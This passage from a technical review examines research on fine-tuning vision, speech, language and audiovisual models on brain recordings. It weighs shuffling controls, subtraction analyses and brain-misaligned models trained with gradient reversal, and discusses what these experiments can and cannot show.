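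Signals from electrodes directly over early visual cortex were the easiest to predict, but prediction accuracy at electrodes slightly further forward was more closely related to robustness. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that later stages of visual processing contribute more. This fits the results with IT, although an EEG electrode picks up signals from a wide area.

### When shuffling gives the wrong impression

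A network trained on real recordings may outperform one trained on shuffled recordings because the real ones helped or because the shuffled ones did harm. Shuffled responses have no consistent relationship to the images, so training a network to predict them may damage features it needs. The results of Jain and colleagues show why researchers also need a network trained without brain data for comparison.

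They trained CORnet-Z on macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT together and tested it on 19 kinds of distortion, with ten random starts for each condition. They compared three ways of matching the network to the brain:

- **Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA)** passes both sets of responses through small networks and makes the results as correlated as possible.
- **VICReg** pulls the two responses to the same image together while keeping the features varied and free of redundancy.
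- **InfoNCE** makes the network's response to an image more similar to the brain's response to that image than to its responses to other images.

| Method | Distortions with a significant gain over no brain data | Effect of shuffling the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DCCA | 0 of 19 | much worse on all 19 |
| VICReg | 4 of 19 | significantly worse on 9 of 19 |
| InfoNCE | 1 of 19 | no effect |

With DCCA, the real recordings easily beat the shuffled ones but gave no significant gain over training without brain data. Someone who saw only the comparison with shuffled recordings would wrongly conclude that the brain data had helped. With InfoNCE, the single improvement could have come from regularisation. Of the three methods, only VICReg has support from both comparisons, and its gain over training without brain data was significant only for contrast, saturation, fog and frost.

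The shuffling method also matters. Federer and colleagues shuffled the images separately for each neuron, which keeps each neuron's range of firing rates but destroys the relationships between neurons. Moving whole response patterns from one image to another would keep those relationships too. If real recordings outperform only the first kind of shuffle, the advantage could come from the general structure of brain activity rather than from responses to particular images.

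### Which information in the recordings helps

Even a perfect shuffling control can't show that a network has learned anything about objects. Shuffling the recordings breaks their link to every property of the images, including simple ones such as brightness. If the brain data helped only because V1 responds similarly to images with similar pixels, training on the real recordings would still work better than training on the shuffled ones.

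*Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the pixel similarity of two images and their similarity as computed by the V1 model from Li and colleagues' mouse experiment. Pixel similarity therefore accounts for about 69% of the variation in the training signal, and the paper proposes using it in place of recordings. Researchers who claim a benefit from V1 data should therefore also compare it with training on pixel similarities.

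Surface features are a less convincing explanation for the robustness gained from matching higher visual areas. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to match seven areas of the human ventral stream. Networks matched to later areas resisted adversarial attacks better than those matched to V1. Training on random signals or on shuffled recordings from V1 or a late area did not produce these gains, so regularisation probably doesn't explain them.

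Shao and colleagues then tested whether the robust networks had simply learned to rely on different levels of detail. An image combines coarse patterns, like the overall layout, with fine ones, like the texture of fur. People recognise objects mainly from a middle band of detail, with about 28 to 56 light-dark cycles across the image. The more a network relied on this band, the more robust it was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Reliance on very coarse patterns also correlated with robustness, at 0.87.

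The researchers then trained new networks to rely on one band or the other, without any brain data. Relying on the middle band made networks less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98. Relying on coarse patterns made them slightly more robust, but training on brain data helped much more while changing the networks' use of detail far less. The new networks gained little or no similarity to the brain. The preference for certain levels of detail therefore seems to be mostly a side effect of matching the later brain areas, and researchers have not yet identified what makes the brain-trained networks robust.

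The same experiment gives reason for caution about the correlation Guo and colleagues found between EEG prediction and robustness, because it showed that a much stronger correlation was not causal.

### Similarity to other brains and recordings

Robustness is only an indirect sign that a network has become more brain-like. Lu, Wang and Golomb (2024), in *Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment*, tested for similarity more directly. They trained ten copies of CORnet-S to classify images and to predict EEG recordings from several layers at once, using a different person's recordings for each copy. They then used RSA to compare the networks with EEG for 200 images from categories not used in training.

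All ten copies of CORnet-S became more similar to the EEG of the person whose recordings they were trained on. The largest improvement was 6 percentage points, or 40% of the original similarity. Copies trained on scrambled EEG matched significantly less well, so regularisation is unlikely to explain the improvement. Each copy matched its own person's EEG best, but it also matched other people's EEG better than the original CORnet-S did, so the training had picked up both individual and shared patterns.

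The networks also better matched fMRI recordings of three other people. A network can't pass this test just by learning the quirks of EEG. Lu and colleagues also report a closer match to human behaviour on two Brain-Score benchmarks. Their evidence on robustness is weaker because, as Guo and colleagues point out, it relies on a simple attack that can make a network look more robust than it is.

Gokce and colleagues found that more pretraining on images eventually stops improving a model's brain scores on fMRI, EEG and MEG, as had already been seen with monkey recordings. To test how far training on recordings can go, they then trained a small vision transformer further on them, using a different dataset each time. They first fitted the readouts and froze them, so only changes inside the network could reduce the error. They alternated brain data with ImageNet images to preserve the network's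 ability to recognise objects.

The network's average brain score across all the datasets rose as it trained on more recordings, with no sign of levelling off, except that one noisy EEG dataset slightly lowered the score. Recordings from later visual areas helped more than those from earlier ones, as in the robustness studies. The improvements carried over to other datasets and recording methods, so the recordings must have supplied some general information about brain responses that more pretraining on images did not.

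However, the gains were moderate. Gokce and colleagues raised brain scores most by fitting the readout on more recordings, which improves the score without changing the vision model.

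## Training speech, language and audiovisual models on brain recordings

Researchers train speech and language models on brain recordings in the hope that the models will predict new recordings more accurately and get better at tasks such as recognising speech or judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model can improve at predicting recordings without improving at these tasks, because features that help predict blood flow in the brain may not help with the tasks.

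### BERT and a chapter of *Harry Potter*

In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned BERT on fMRI recordings of nine people and MEG recordings of eight as they read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The chapter's 5,176 words appeared on a screen one at a time, for half a second each.

For each fMRI image, BERT received the 20 words from the previous ten seconds, and a linear layer predicted the image from BERT's summary of them. The researchers first trained only the linear layer, then all of BERT's weights as well. To predict MEG, they also gave the linear layer each word's length and overall frequency, so training was less likely to make BERT represent these surface features.

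They tested the model on a scanner run left out of training. For each voxel, they checked whether the prediction for 20 images was closer to the true responses than to those for 20 other images. Tuned BERT passed this check more often than frozen BERT, especially in language areas.

The researchers also fine-tuned BERT on recordings from the person whose brain activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted a new linear layer for each of the other participants. This model still predicted their brain activity better than the original BERT did, so the training had captured something common to the readers. Training on MEG before fMRI improved predictions for some people but not others.

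Schwartz and colleagues didn't run a control with mismatched recordings. They also didn't test whether further ordinary training on the chapter would have helped, so some of the improvement could come from BERT's extra exposure to the text.

### Brain-tuning a speech model

Moussa and colleagues introduced the term "brain-tuning" and applied the method to models that process sound instead of text. Earlier work had found that such models matched the brain's language areas mostly through low-level properties of speech, such as which frequencies are loud. Moussa and colleagues hoped that training on recordings from these areas would give the models more information about meaning.

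They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 27 podcast stories, or 6.4 hours of audio. They cut the audio into overlapping 16-second windows and paired these with fMRI images, allowing for the delay in the blood response. They kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person, most in language areas and the rest in auditory cortex.

The training itself follows the steps in the first section. With $o_1, \dots, o_N$ as the speech model's outputs for one window, $W$ as the linear layer and $y$ as the recorded image, the loss is

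$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert\, y - W\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} o_n \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Every voxel counts equally in this loss, so the language areas influence the model more than the much smaller auditory cortex does. The number of usable voxels also varies from person to person, so the researchers trained a separate model for each.

They tuned three models with about 90 million parameters each: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, the part that processes incoming sound. For comparison, they repeated the training with other targets.

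| Training target | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| fMRI recordings permuted in blocks | Would any brain-like signal help? |
| The model's original training task, on the same stories | Is extra audio enough? |
| Activity of a larger speech model, Whisper Medium | Would any rich description of the speech help? |
| Activity of a text model, GPT-2 Medium or Llama 2 7B | Does information about words explain the gains? |

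### Predicting new people and new stories

Brain-tuning raised the brain score in language areas by about 30% for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. It made no significant difference for Whisper, or for any model in primary auditory cortex. Tuning on permuted recordings or on the larger speech model lowered the score below the original model's.

Moussa and colleagues then tested how much the match depended on low-level sound. They predicted a model's activity from features such as the sound's frequencies or its pairs of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), subtracted that prediction, and measured the brain score again. With $B_o$ as the original score and $B_r$ as the score after the subtraction, the impact of a feature is

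$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{B_o - B_r}{B_o} .$$

In language areas, brain-tuning lowered $R$ for all three models, including Whisper. $R$ can fall even if a model represents sound no less than before. For example, if removing sound features lowers the original model's score from 0.20 to 0.10, the impact is 50%. If tuning raises the score to 0.26 and removal then lowers it to 0.16, the loss is still 0.10, but the impact is only 38%. Even so, the extra 0.06 doesn't depend on the sound features, which is what matters for the researchers' claim.

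*BrainWavLM* (2025), by Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, used LoRA to tune another speech model, WavLM. Moussa and Toneva report that this improved prediction for the person whose recordings the model was trained on and for another person. Negi and colleagues studied brain-tuning the same year in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*.

Moussa and Toneva then trained one speech model on brain recordings from three people. They mapped the recordings onto a common brain surface so that they could use the same linear layer for everyone. For each stretch of audio, they updated the model on each person's response in turn, which worked better than averaging the responses first.

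When its readout was fitted on only a fifth of a new person's recordings, the jointly tuned model matched the score that the original model reached with all of them. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much data as the jointly tuned model. With all the recordings, the jointly tuned model scored up to 50% higher than the original. On a separate dataset of 16 people listening to a new story, it did almost as well as a model tuned on those 16 people.

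Continuing the model's original training on the same stories didn't raise its brain score. Tuning it on Llama 2's activity raised the score, but by less than tuning on the brain recordings did, and this smaller gain levelled off as the researchers added data. Extra audio therefore can't explain the improvement from the recordings, and information from a text model can explain only part of it.

### Adapters on large audiovisual models

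These speech models are tiny by current standards. Ying and colleagues tuned nine much larger models, with 4.7 to 104 billion parameters, on brain recordings from four people who had watched several films and many episodes of the sitcom *Friends*. The models processed the video, the soundtrack and a transcript together.

Adapters raised the average correlation for each of the nine models by 0.032 to 0.066 on a season left out of training. Qwen3-Omni, which predicted the recordings best, rose from 0.291 to 0.326. The 104-billion-parameter model reached 0.323, although it is more than three times as large as Qwen3-Omni.

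The adapter's gain depends a good deal on the readout. With a more flexible readout based on attention, the frozen Qwen3-Omni reached 0.312, and the adapter raised this to 0.331, a gain of only 0.019. The better readout alone added 0.021 to the frozen model's score, more than half the adapter's original gain.

To test whether the adapter needed recordings that matched the film, the researchers joined each person's recordings into one sequence, shifted it by 7 to 55 hours of scanning time, and cut it up again. The training targets were still real brain responses with their natural slow changes, but they belonged to other scenes. After training the adapter on these targets, the researchers fitted a new readout to correctly matched recordings.

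| Recordings used in training | Frozen model | Model with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the film | 0.291 | 0.326 |
| Shifted against the film | 0.262 | 0.187 |

With shifted recordings, the adapter lowered the score in 996 of 1,000 brain regions, so the gain doesn't come from general properties of fMRI signals. (The frozen model also scored lower, because the researchers had trained a small layer between it and the readout on the same shifted data.) But as with shuffled images, this control can't show whether the adapter learned about the story or only simple properties of the film, such as loudness and cuts between scenes.

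The gain carried over to new people. Ying and colleagues trained an adapter on recordings from three people and fitted only a new readout for the fourth. The adapter kept 97% of the improvement seen in people whose recordings were used to train it.

They also tested the model on 20 people who watched a feature film in a different scanner at another site. They kept the adapter and the readout unchanged, averaging the readouts of the original four people. The adapter raised the correlation from 43.5% to 54.6% of the noise ceiling. This gain of 11.1 percentage points is about the same as the 10.7 points on *Friends*. Squaring the two percentages gives a rise from roughly 19% to 30% of the explainable variance.

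These tests make it unlikely that the adapter mainly learned the habits of four viewers or the quirks of one scanner. They are weaker evidence that it learned more than surface features, because people in any scanner respond to loud noises and sudden movement. Ying and colleagues found that nine simple properties, including brightness, motion, loudness and the number of words spoken, predicted the average output of 261 models with a correlation of 0.48. The frozen models may already have represented these properties, so we can't tell from this correlation how much of the adapter's gain the properties explain.

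### From slow recordings to fast ones

A model tuned and tested on fMRI may have learned something specific to blood-flow signals. Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) checked for this in *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*. They followed the *BrainWavLM* procedure to tune a separate copy of WavLM for each of three people, using fMRI from 18 to 20 hours of stories per person. They then froze the models and fitted new readouts to ECoG recordings of nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast.

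The tuned models predicted the ECoG recordings better than the original did. The largest gains were in auditory cortex, with smaller ones in other language areas. Tuning improved predictions even for fluctuations too fast for fMRI to record. A scanner that takes one image every two seconds can't capture fluctuations faster than one cycle every four seconds. Tuning reduced the power of the prediction error by 1.16% for fluctuations slower than that limit and by 0.60% for faster ones. Both reductions are small but statistically clear.

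Slow recordings can teach a model about fast events because the blood response adds up fast activity. If a patch of auditory cortex responds to every syllable, its blood flow rises during rapid speech. The scanner records only this rise, but a model has to detect the syllables to predict it. Most of the usable fMRI signal varies at less than one cycle every ten seconds. When Vaidya and colleagues halved the sampling rate of the fMRI data before tuning, the models did not predict ECoG significantly worse.

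The improvement grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of stories used for tuning. This trend appeared in 176 of the 219 electrodes whose activity the original WavLM predicted with a correlation above 0.1. Jia's L-PACT test had found no basic responses to words in the Podcast ECoG dataset. Since WavLM could predict activity at those 219 electrodes, that failure was probably due at least partly to how Jia processed the recordings.

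Vaidya and colleagues compared their tuned models only with the original WavLM. They didn't test whether tuning on mismatched brain recordings or training on extra audio could explain the gains. Moussa and colleagues had found that neither permuted recordings nor extra audio helped other speech models, which makes both explanations less likely for WavLM but doesn't rule them out.

### Do tuned models get better at tasks?

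Schwartz and colleagues tested two of their tuned models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks on which performance did not correlate with brain scores in the 2021 ranking of 43 models. They tuned one on MEG first and the other on MEG and fMRI together. The table gives some of the scores.

| Task | Original BERT | MEG first | MEG and fMRI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 61.0 | 65.4 | 62.0 |
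| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.0 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 57.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 93.0 | 93.2 | 91.6 |
| How similar in meaning are two sentences? (STS-B) | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.6 |

The largest gain, 4.4 points on RTE, is about 12 of the test's 277 examples. The original BERT's scores are also published figures, not results from a new run under the same conditions. On STS-B, which tests meaning most directly, both tuned models did slightly worse. Schwartz and colleagues sensibly conclude only that brain-tuning did no harm.

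Moussa and colleagues make a stronger claim for speech. They tested their models on six tasks, from transcribing speech to recognising the speaker's emotion. The brain-tuned models improved on every task except emotion recognition, where one improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Models tuned on permuted recordings generally did worse than the original models, and extra audio made almost no difference. The paper shows the gains only in charts, without stating their size.

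The researchers call these gains semantic because the largest came on two tasks that also benefited from tuning on text models. But neither task requires much understanding. One is to identify which of 39 phonemes occur in a clip. The other is to sort sentences from TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, into three types: dialect sentences, compact sentences with a wide range of sounds, and more natural sentences. Every speaker in TIMIT reads the same two dialect sentences, so a classifier can learn to recognise those two by sound alone.

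A model could also use information about words to do both tasks without understanding them, because knowing which word someone said reveals its phonemes. A better test of meaning was to match each spoken request to one of 46 actions, such as setting an alarm. Brain-tuned models improved on this too, but Moussa and colleagues cite earlier work in which speech models relied on sound even for this kind of task.

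Their most direct evidence about meaning comes from comparing each of 2,000 words with words of similar meaning and words of similar sound. Speech models usually represent "divine" as closer to "divide" than to "god". Brain-tuning reduced this bias toward sound in the late layers. This supports the claim that the models gained some information about word meaning, but it doesn't test whether they understand a story.

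The effects by layer are harder to interpret. In *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025), the original models matched language areas best in their upper-middle layers, while the brain-tuned models matched them best in their late layers. The late layers also became the best at the two phoneme-related tasks, but recognition of single words didn't improve.

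Moussa and Toneva conclude that brain-tuning gives the models a more brain-like order of processing, from sound to meaning. But the models are trained to predict the recordings from their final layer, and most of the voxels are in language areas, so the late layers would probably match those areas best even if the models' processing had not become more brain-like. Running the same analysis on a model tuned on Llama 2's activity would help show whether the new order depends on brain data.

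Comparing brain-tuning with tuning on Llama 2 is also the best way to judge how large the task gains are. For Wav2vec 2.0, tuning on Llama 2 worked slightly better than brain-tuning on the two tasks with the largest gains. In the later study with several listeners, brain-tuning matched it on the same two tasks once the researchers used all their data, about 48 hours of recordings from three people. A freely available text model therefore provided about the same benefit on these tasks without any scanning.

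Brain-tuning also brought the 90-million-parameter HuBERT close to the task performance of a version with about 320 million parameters that had not been brain-tuned. The gains were smaller for larger models, at least with the same amount of brain data. None of these comparisons tests brain-tuning against training on labelled examples of the task itself, which is the usual way to improve a model. They also cover few tasks, whereas Merlin and Toneva tested their brain-tuned text models on more than 200 language datasets.

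### Sound or spoken meaning?

A higher brain score doesn't show whether a model has learned more about sound or about meaning. Vaidya and colleagues cite *BrainWavLM* as evidence that tuning on phonemes or on semantic representations can also make speech models more brain-like. Ying and colleagues measured how much the picture, the soundtrack and the transcript each contributed to the predictions before and after tuning.

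The researchers tested all eight combinations of audio, video and text in which the content of each input was either kept or replaced with an uninformative average. They then calculated Shapley values, which credit each input with its average effect across these combinations. Audio contributed 39% more in the tuned Qwen3-Omni than in the frozen model and video contributed 5% more, while text contributed 17% less.

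This doesn't mean that the model came to rely less on words, because the soundtrack and the transcript contain the same dialogue. Suppose a model scores 0.10 with either input alone and also 0.10 with both. Each input then gets half the credit, 0.05. If the score with the transcript alone falls to 0.04 and nothing else changes, the credits become

$$\text{audio: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10-0.04) = 0.08, \qquad \text{text: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0.04) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10-0.10) = 0.02 .$$

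The credit for text drops by more than half, although the model predicts just as well and may be using the same words.

Ying and colleagues found signs that the tuned model relies less on the transcript than the frozen model does. Removing the transcript lowered the frozen model's score by 0.016, but the tuned model's by only 0.010. They conclude that the tuned model gets from the spoken dialogue the information that the frozen model got from the transcript.

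That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the score with audio alone rose by 0.050, from 0.197 to 0.248, while the score with the transcript alone fell by less than 0.007. Audio became the most important input in 249 brain regions, and in 246 of these it replaced video rather than text. The soundtrack also contains music, tone of voice and studio audience laughter, any of which could help predict brain activity.

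The location of the changes doesn't settle the question either. In Ying and colleagues' results, the relative increase in audio's contribution was smallest in auditory cortex and largest in regions that had depended on audio least. This could be because the model learned more about the meaning of speech, which affects activity in much of the brain. But a small contribution can easily grow by a large percentage, and music and laughter also affect regions outside auditory cortex. In Vaidya and colleagues' ECoG recordings, by contrast, predictions improved most in auditory cortex, which suggests that brain-tuning can also improve how a model represents sound.

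The adapter most plausibly learned about both. To separate the two, researchers could make the speech unintelligible while keeping its loudness, rhythm and pitch, remove the transcript, and compare the tuned model with the frozen one. If the advantage of tuning came from spoken meaning, most of that advantage should disappear. They could then keep the words and their timing but change the voice and remove any music and laughter. An advantage based on meaning should survive this change. Both tests are necessary because a tuned model might do badly on any unfamiliar soundtrack.

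Another test would use brain recordings from people who read a story silently. Researchers could play the audio version to a speech model tuned on listeners' brain recordings, then use the model to predict activity in the readers' language areas. If tuning improved those predictions, the improvement couldn't come from the brain's response to sound. Researchers would still have to control for word rate, since readers and listeners both respond to how quickly words arrive.

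## Removing information to see what the match depends on

Researchers can also alter the model's activity instead of the soundtrack. To test what a brain score depends on, they can remove one property, such as sentence length, from the model's features and check whether the score falls. They can also remove whatever predicts brain activity and check whether the model gets worse at language, which tests whether its performance depends on its similarity to the brain.

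### Subtracting a property from the features

In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022) gave BERT the text of a story that 18 people had heard in a scanner. They labelled each word with six properties of its sentence: length, how deeply the phrases nest (tree depth), the order of the largest phrases (top constituents), the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, and whether the object is singular or plural.

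The researchers removed a property by predicting BERT's activity from the property's labels, subtracting the prediction, and fitting a new readout on what was left. Moussa and colleagues later applied the same subtraction to speech sounds. Other traces of the property may survive, but a linear readout can make little use of them.

The removal worked. In BERT's seventh layer, a classifier identified the tense of the main verb 89% of the time before the removal and 43% afterwards, which is no better than guessing. Removing any of the six properties significantly lowered the brain score in every layer. A substantial part of the score remained after the researchers removed all six, so the match also depends on something else.

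BERT's middle layers match the brain best, and the two grammatical properties, top constituents and tree depth, seemed to explain this peak better than the others. Across layers, the drop in the classifier's accuracy after removing a property correlated with the drop in brain score at 0.45 for top constituents and 0.44 for tree depth, but only 0.22 for sentence length. BERT has only 12 layers, so these correlations are weak evidence.

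As with variance partitioning, properties that vary together are hard to separate, so a fall in the score doesn't prove that the brain responds to the removed property. Suppose that sentence length and complexity have a correlation of 0.6, and that a model feature and a brain area both track complexity perfectly. Subtracting what length predicts removes 0.6² = 36% of the feature's variance, and its correlation with the brain area drops from 1 to √0.64 = 0.80, even though neither the feature nor the brain area represents length. Oota, Gupta and Toneva acknowledge this problem and suggest larger datasets, but more stories won't help much if the two properties go together in ordinary language.

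They also removed a random label as a control, which had no significant effect. But they drew the random label separately for each word, while most of the real labels stay the same for a whole sentence. Each fMRI image covers several words, so a label that changes from word to word largely averages out, and removing it could have had little effect. Shuffling the real labels between sentences would have been a fairer control, though it might well have given the same result.

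Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a stricter control in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a long list of features. Only a few are active at a time, so people can often say what each one responds to. GPT-4 sorted the features of GPT2-xl into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two graduate students checked a sample. The researchers then replaced the semantic features in one layer with their average values and refitted the readout that predicts the brain recordings from that layer. The correlation between its predictions and the recordings of eight people fell from 0.304 to 0.194, a loss of about 60% of the explained variance.

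When the readout was not refitted, removing the semantic features reduced the match most (0.14), followed by removing random features with the same total variance (0.06) and removing the syntactic features (0.02). These drops are hard to interpret as shares of variance because the full model explained only 0.092, but their order is informative. No random set was matched to the syntactic features, so the comparison between meaning and grammar still lacks a proper control.

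### What speech models lose with the sound

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, removed simple properties of text and sound from three text models (BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5) and two speech models (Wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper). The brain recordings came from six people who had both read and listened to the same 11 stories.

When the researchers removed basic features of speech or text, the text models kept most of their brain score in language areas, while the speech models' scores fell to chance. Removing 108 phonological features, which describe speech sounds by traits such as whether they are vowels or consonants, lowered Wav2vec 2.0's score in those areas by 80% to 100%. Removing the number of letters lowered BERT's score by at most 20%. The speech models did no better when the researchers gave them up to 64 seconds of audio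 at a time instead of two.

The researchers conclude that speech models lack the kind of meaning that the brain's language areas represent, a problem that brain-tuning was later developed to fix. The conclusion is probably right for these models, but the subtraction may remove some information about words along with the sounds. One set of features records which of 858 pairs of neighbouring sounds occur in each scan, and anyone who knew the pairs could guess many of the words. Removing this set lowered even BERT's score in language areas by 20% to 40%. Oota, Çelik and colleagues suspect this is because a pair of sounds can be a whole short word.

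Larger speech models may capture meaning better. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) compared speech models with electrode recordings of people listening to a podcast. Familiar features of speech, including grammar and meaning as well as acoustics and phonemes, explained most of the match. Larger models and those given longer context contained more information about brain-relevant meaning.

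In early auditory cortex, the speech models kept a considerable part of their score after every removal, so the models and the brain share some information about sound that the researchers' long list of features doesn't cover.

### The word-length case

Text models also predict activity in early auditory cortex, although they have never processed a sound. Toneva (2026) uses this as a warning about brain scores in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, an essay in *The Transmitter*. Words with more letters usually have more phonemes. The auditory cortex responds to the phonemes and the model represents the number of letters, so the model seems to process speech when it is "actually just counting characters". Toneva reports that when her group located and disturbed the model's information about word length, its ability to predict auditory cortex activity "immediately vanished".

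Of the published experiments, the one by Oota, Çelik and colleagues best fits this description. They found that simple text features, most importantly the number of letters, accounted for almost all of the text models' match with early auditory cortex. Their experiment differs from the essay's account in two ways that affect what it can show.

The first difference is that the researchers removed the number of letters in each two-second scan, not the length of each word. A scan can contain many letters because the words are long or because the speaker is talking fast. Speaking rate may well matter more. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) found that the number of words per scan alone strongly predicted activity in auditory cortex.

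Second, they subtracted the property from activity they had already extracted and did not disturb the model while it was running. The result therefore shows what the readout relied on, but not how the model uses word length. Part of the match may not come from the model. If the step that matches words to scans adds up the vectors of all the words in a scan, the total reflects the number of words, much as it reflected sentence length in untrained GPT2-xl.

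Letter counts may not be the whole explanation. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* used features that measure how much each earlier word influenced a language model's prediction of the next one. These features predicted activity in primary auditory cortex best, at about 60% of the noise ceiling, and explained some variance that an acoustic baseline did not. The baseline may have missed part of the sound, or auditory cortex may receive some information about linguistic context.

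Toneva points out that researchers caught the problem only because they already knew what auditory cortex does. Caucheteux and King could recognise a similar side effect in visual cortex for much the same reason.

### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva reversed the experiment by training BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion parameters) to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting words well. They call these brain-misaligned models. The recordings came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. The researchers trained separate models for each person and each held-out part of the text.

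The method is gradient reversal, and the loss is again the weighted sum of a language part $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ and a brain part $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}$. The weights $\phi$ of the brain output, which predicts the fMRI response, follow the gradient downhill as usual, so this output keeps getting better at finding brain-related information in the model's activity. The model's own trainable weights $\theta$, here a LoRA adapter, receive the brain gradient with its sign reversed. With $\eta$ as the step size, the updates are

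$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\omega_{\text{ba}} \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}, \qquad
\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\omega_{\text{lm}} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} - \omega_{\text{ba}} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ba}}\big).$$

The brain output is trained to predict the recordings, while a reversed gradient trains the model to remove the information that output uses. The researchers defined the brain loss as the negative of the average squared correlation. The square matters because a correlation of −0.3 carries as much information about the recording as one of +0.3. Without the square, the model could satisfy the reversed gradient by making the predictions consistently wrong, and a new readout could recover the information by flipping the sign. With the square, the model can do no better than a correlation of zero.

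For comparison, the researchers trained a brain-preserving model in the same way, including the reversed gradient, but shuffled the order of the fMRI images. They also trained a brain-tuned model on the correct recordings without reversing the gradient.

They tested all the models on Holmes, a collection of more than 200 datasets covering syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity to answer a question about a text, such as whether a word is a noun. They repeated this from six random starts. A model wins a dataset if its probes do significantly better than the other model's.

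### What the misaligned models lost

On average across the six combinations of model and stories, the brain-preserving models won significantly more often than the brain-misaligned ones, though the results varied a good deal between combinations.

| Model and stories | People with a significantly lower brain score after misalignment | Preserving model ahead of misaligned model? | Brain-tuned model ahead of untouched model? |
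|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | yes (p < 0.001) | no significant lead |
| BERT, *Moth* | 6 of 6 | yes (p < 0.01) | yes (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | not quite (p = 0.055) | no significant lead |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | 3 of 6 | inconsistent | yes (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | yes (p < 0.001) | yes (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, *Moth* | unclear | yes (p < 0.001) | yes (p < 0.01) |

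(For the last row, the paper gives eight people, although the dataset has only six.)

Merlin and Toneva kept a person's models in the comparison only if the manipulation had succeeded, meaning that the brain score fell significantly and the two models predicted words about equally well. For BERT on *Harry Potter*, six of the eight people met both conditions. This selection is reasonable because a failed manipulation can't test anything, but the averages therefore describe only the cases where removal worked. Removal was weaker for GPT-2 on the *Moth* stories, so the inconsistent result there is weak evidence against the main finding.

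The researchers emphasise semantics and syntax, but none of the five areas showed a significant difference when they averaged over all six combinations of model and dataset. In individual combinations, BERT on *Harry Potter* did worse in all five areas, and Llama on the *Moth* stories did worse in syntax and morphology.

Win rates also don't measure the size of the losses. The six runs of each probe capture only the variation from training the probe, not from retraining the language model. A difference of a fraction of a point could therefore count as a win if it appeared in all six runs.

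The brain-tuned models beat the brain-preserving ones in every combination, which Merlin and Toneva take as further support. But the preserving models may have got worse because they were trained with a reversed gradient, while the brain-tuned models were not. The results for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* suggest this explanation. The brain-tuned models had significantly higher brain scores than the preserving ones for only two of the eight people, yet they did clearly better on the language tasks (p < 0.001). They had no significant overall lead over the untouched GPT-2. A fair control for brain-tuning would use permuted recordings without the reversal.

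Comparing the brain-tuned models with the untouched ones avoids this problem but introduces another, because only the tuned models had been trained to predict words in the stories. Even so, the untouched model did better in some settings, and the average advantage of brain-tuning was not significant in any of the five areas.

### Necessary, or merely shared?

Merlin and Toneva write that their results suggest brain alignment "is necessary to maintain linguistic competence". Their own models are evidence against a literal reading of that claim, because the brain-misaligned models lost much of their match with the brain and still predicted words about as well as the brain-preserving ones. This evidence is limited, since a non-significant difference doesn't prove equality and the researchers tested word prediction only on held-out parts of the same stories. Still, a language model can evidently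 lose a good deal of brain alignment without becoming much worse at predicting words.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that removing whatever in BERT and Llama predicts brain recordings also removes something that helps with language tasks. This would happen if the brain and the tasks just depended on the same information. A reader's brain recordings carry information about word meanings, grammar and sentence length. Making the recordings unpredictable from the model's representations requires obscuring that information, so probes can't detect it either.

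The subtraction experiments make this rival explanation quite plausible. Oota, Gupta and Toneva removed six properties from BERT, and each removal lowered the brain score. All six are also among the tasks in Holmes. If removing tense makes a model worse at predicting the brain, then training a model to predict the brain poorly may well remove some information about tense, and a probe for tense would then do worse. Both results could occur even if similarity to the brain doesn't help the model.

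People's eye movements while reading also depend on word length, grammar and meaning. If researchers trained a model so that its activity no longer predicted eye movements, it would probably do worse on the same probes, but few people would conclude that a language model needs to match human eye movements to do well.

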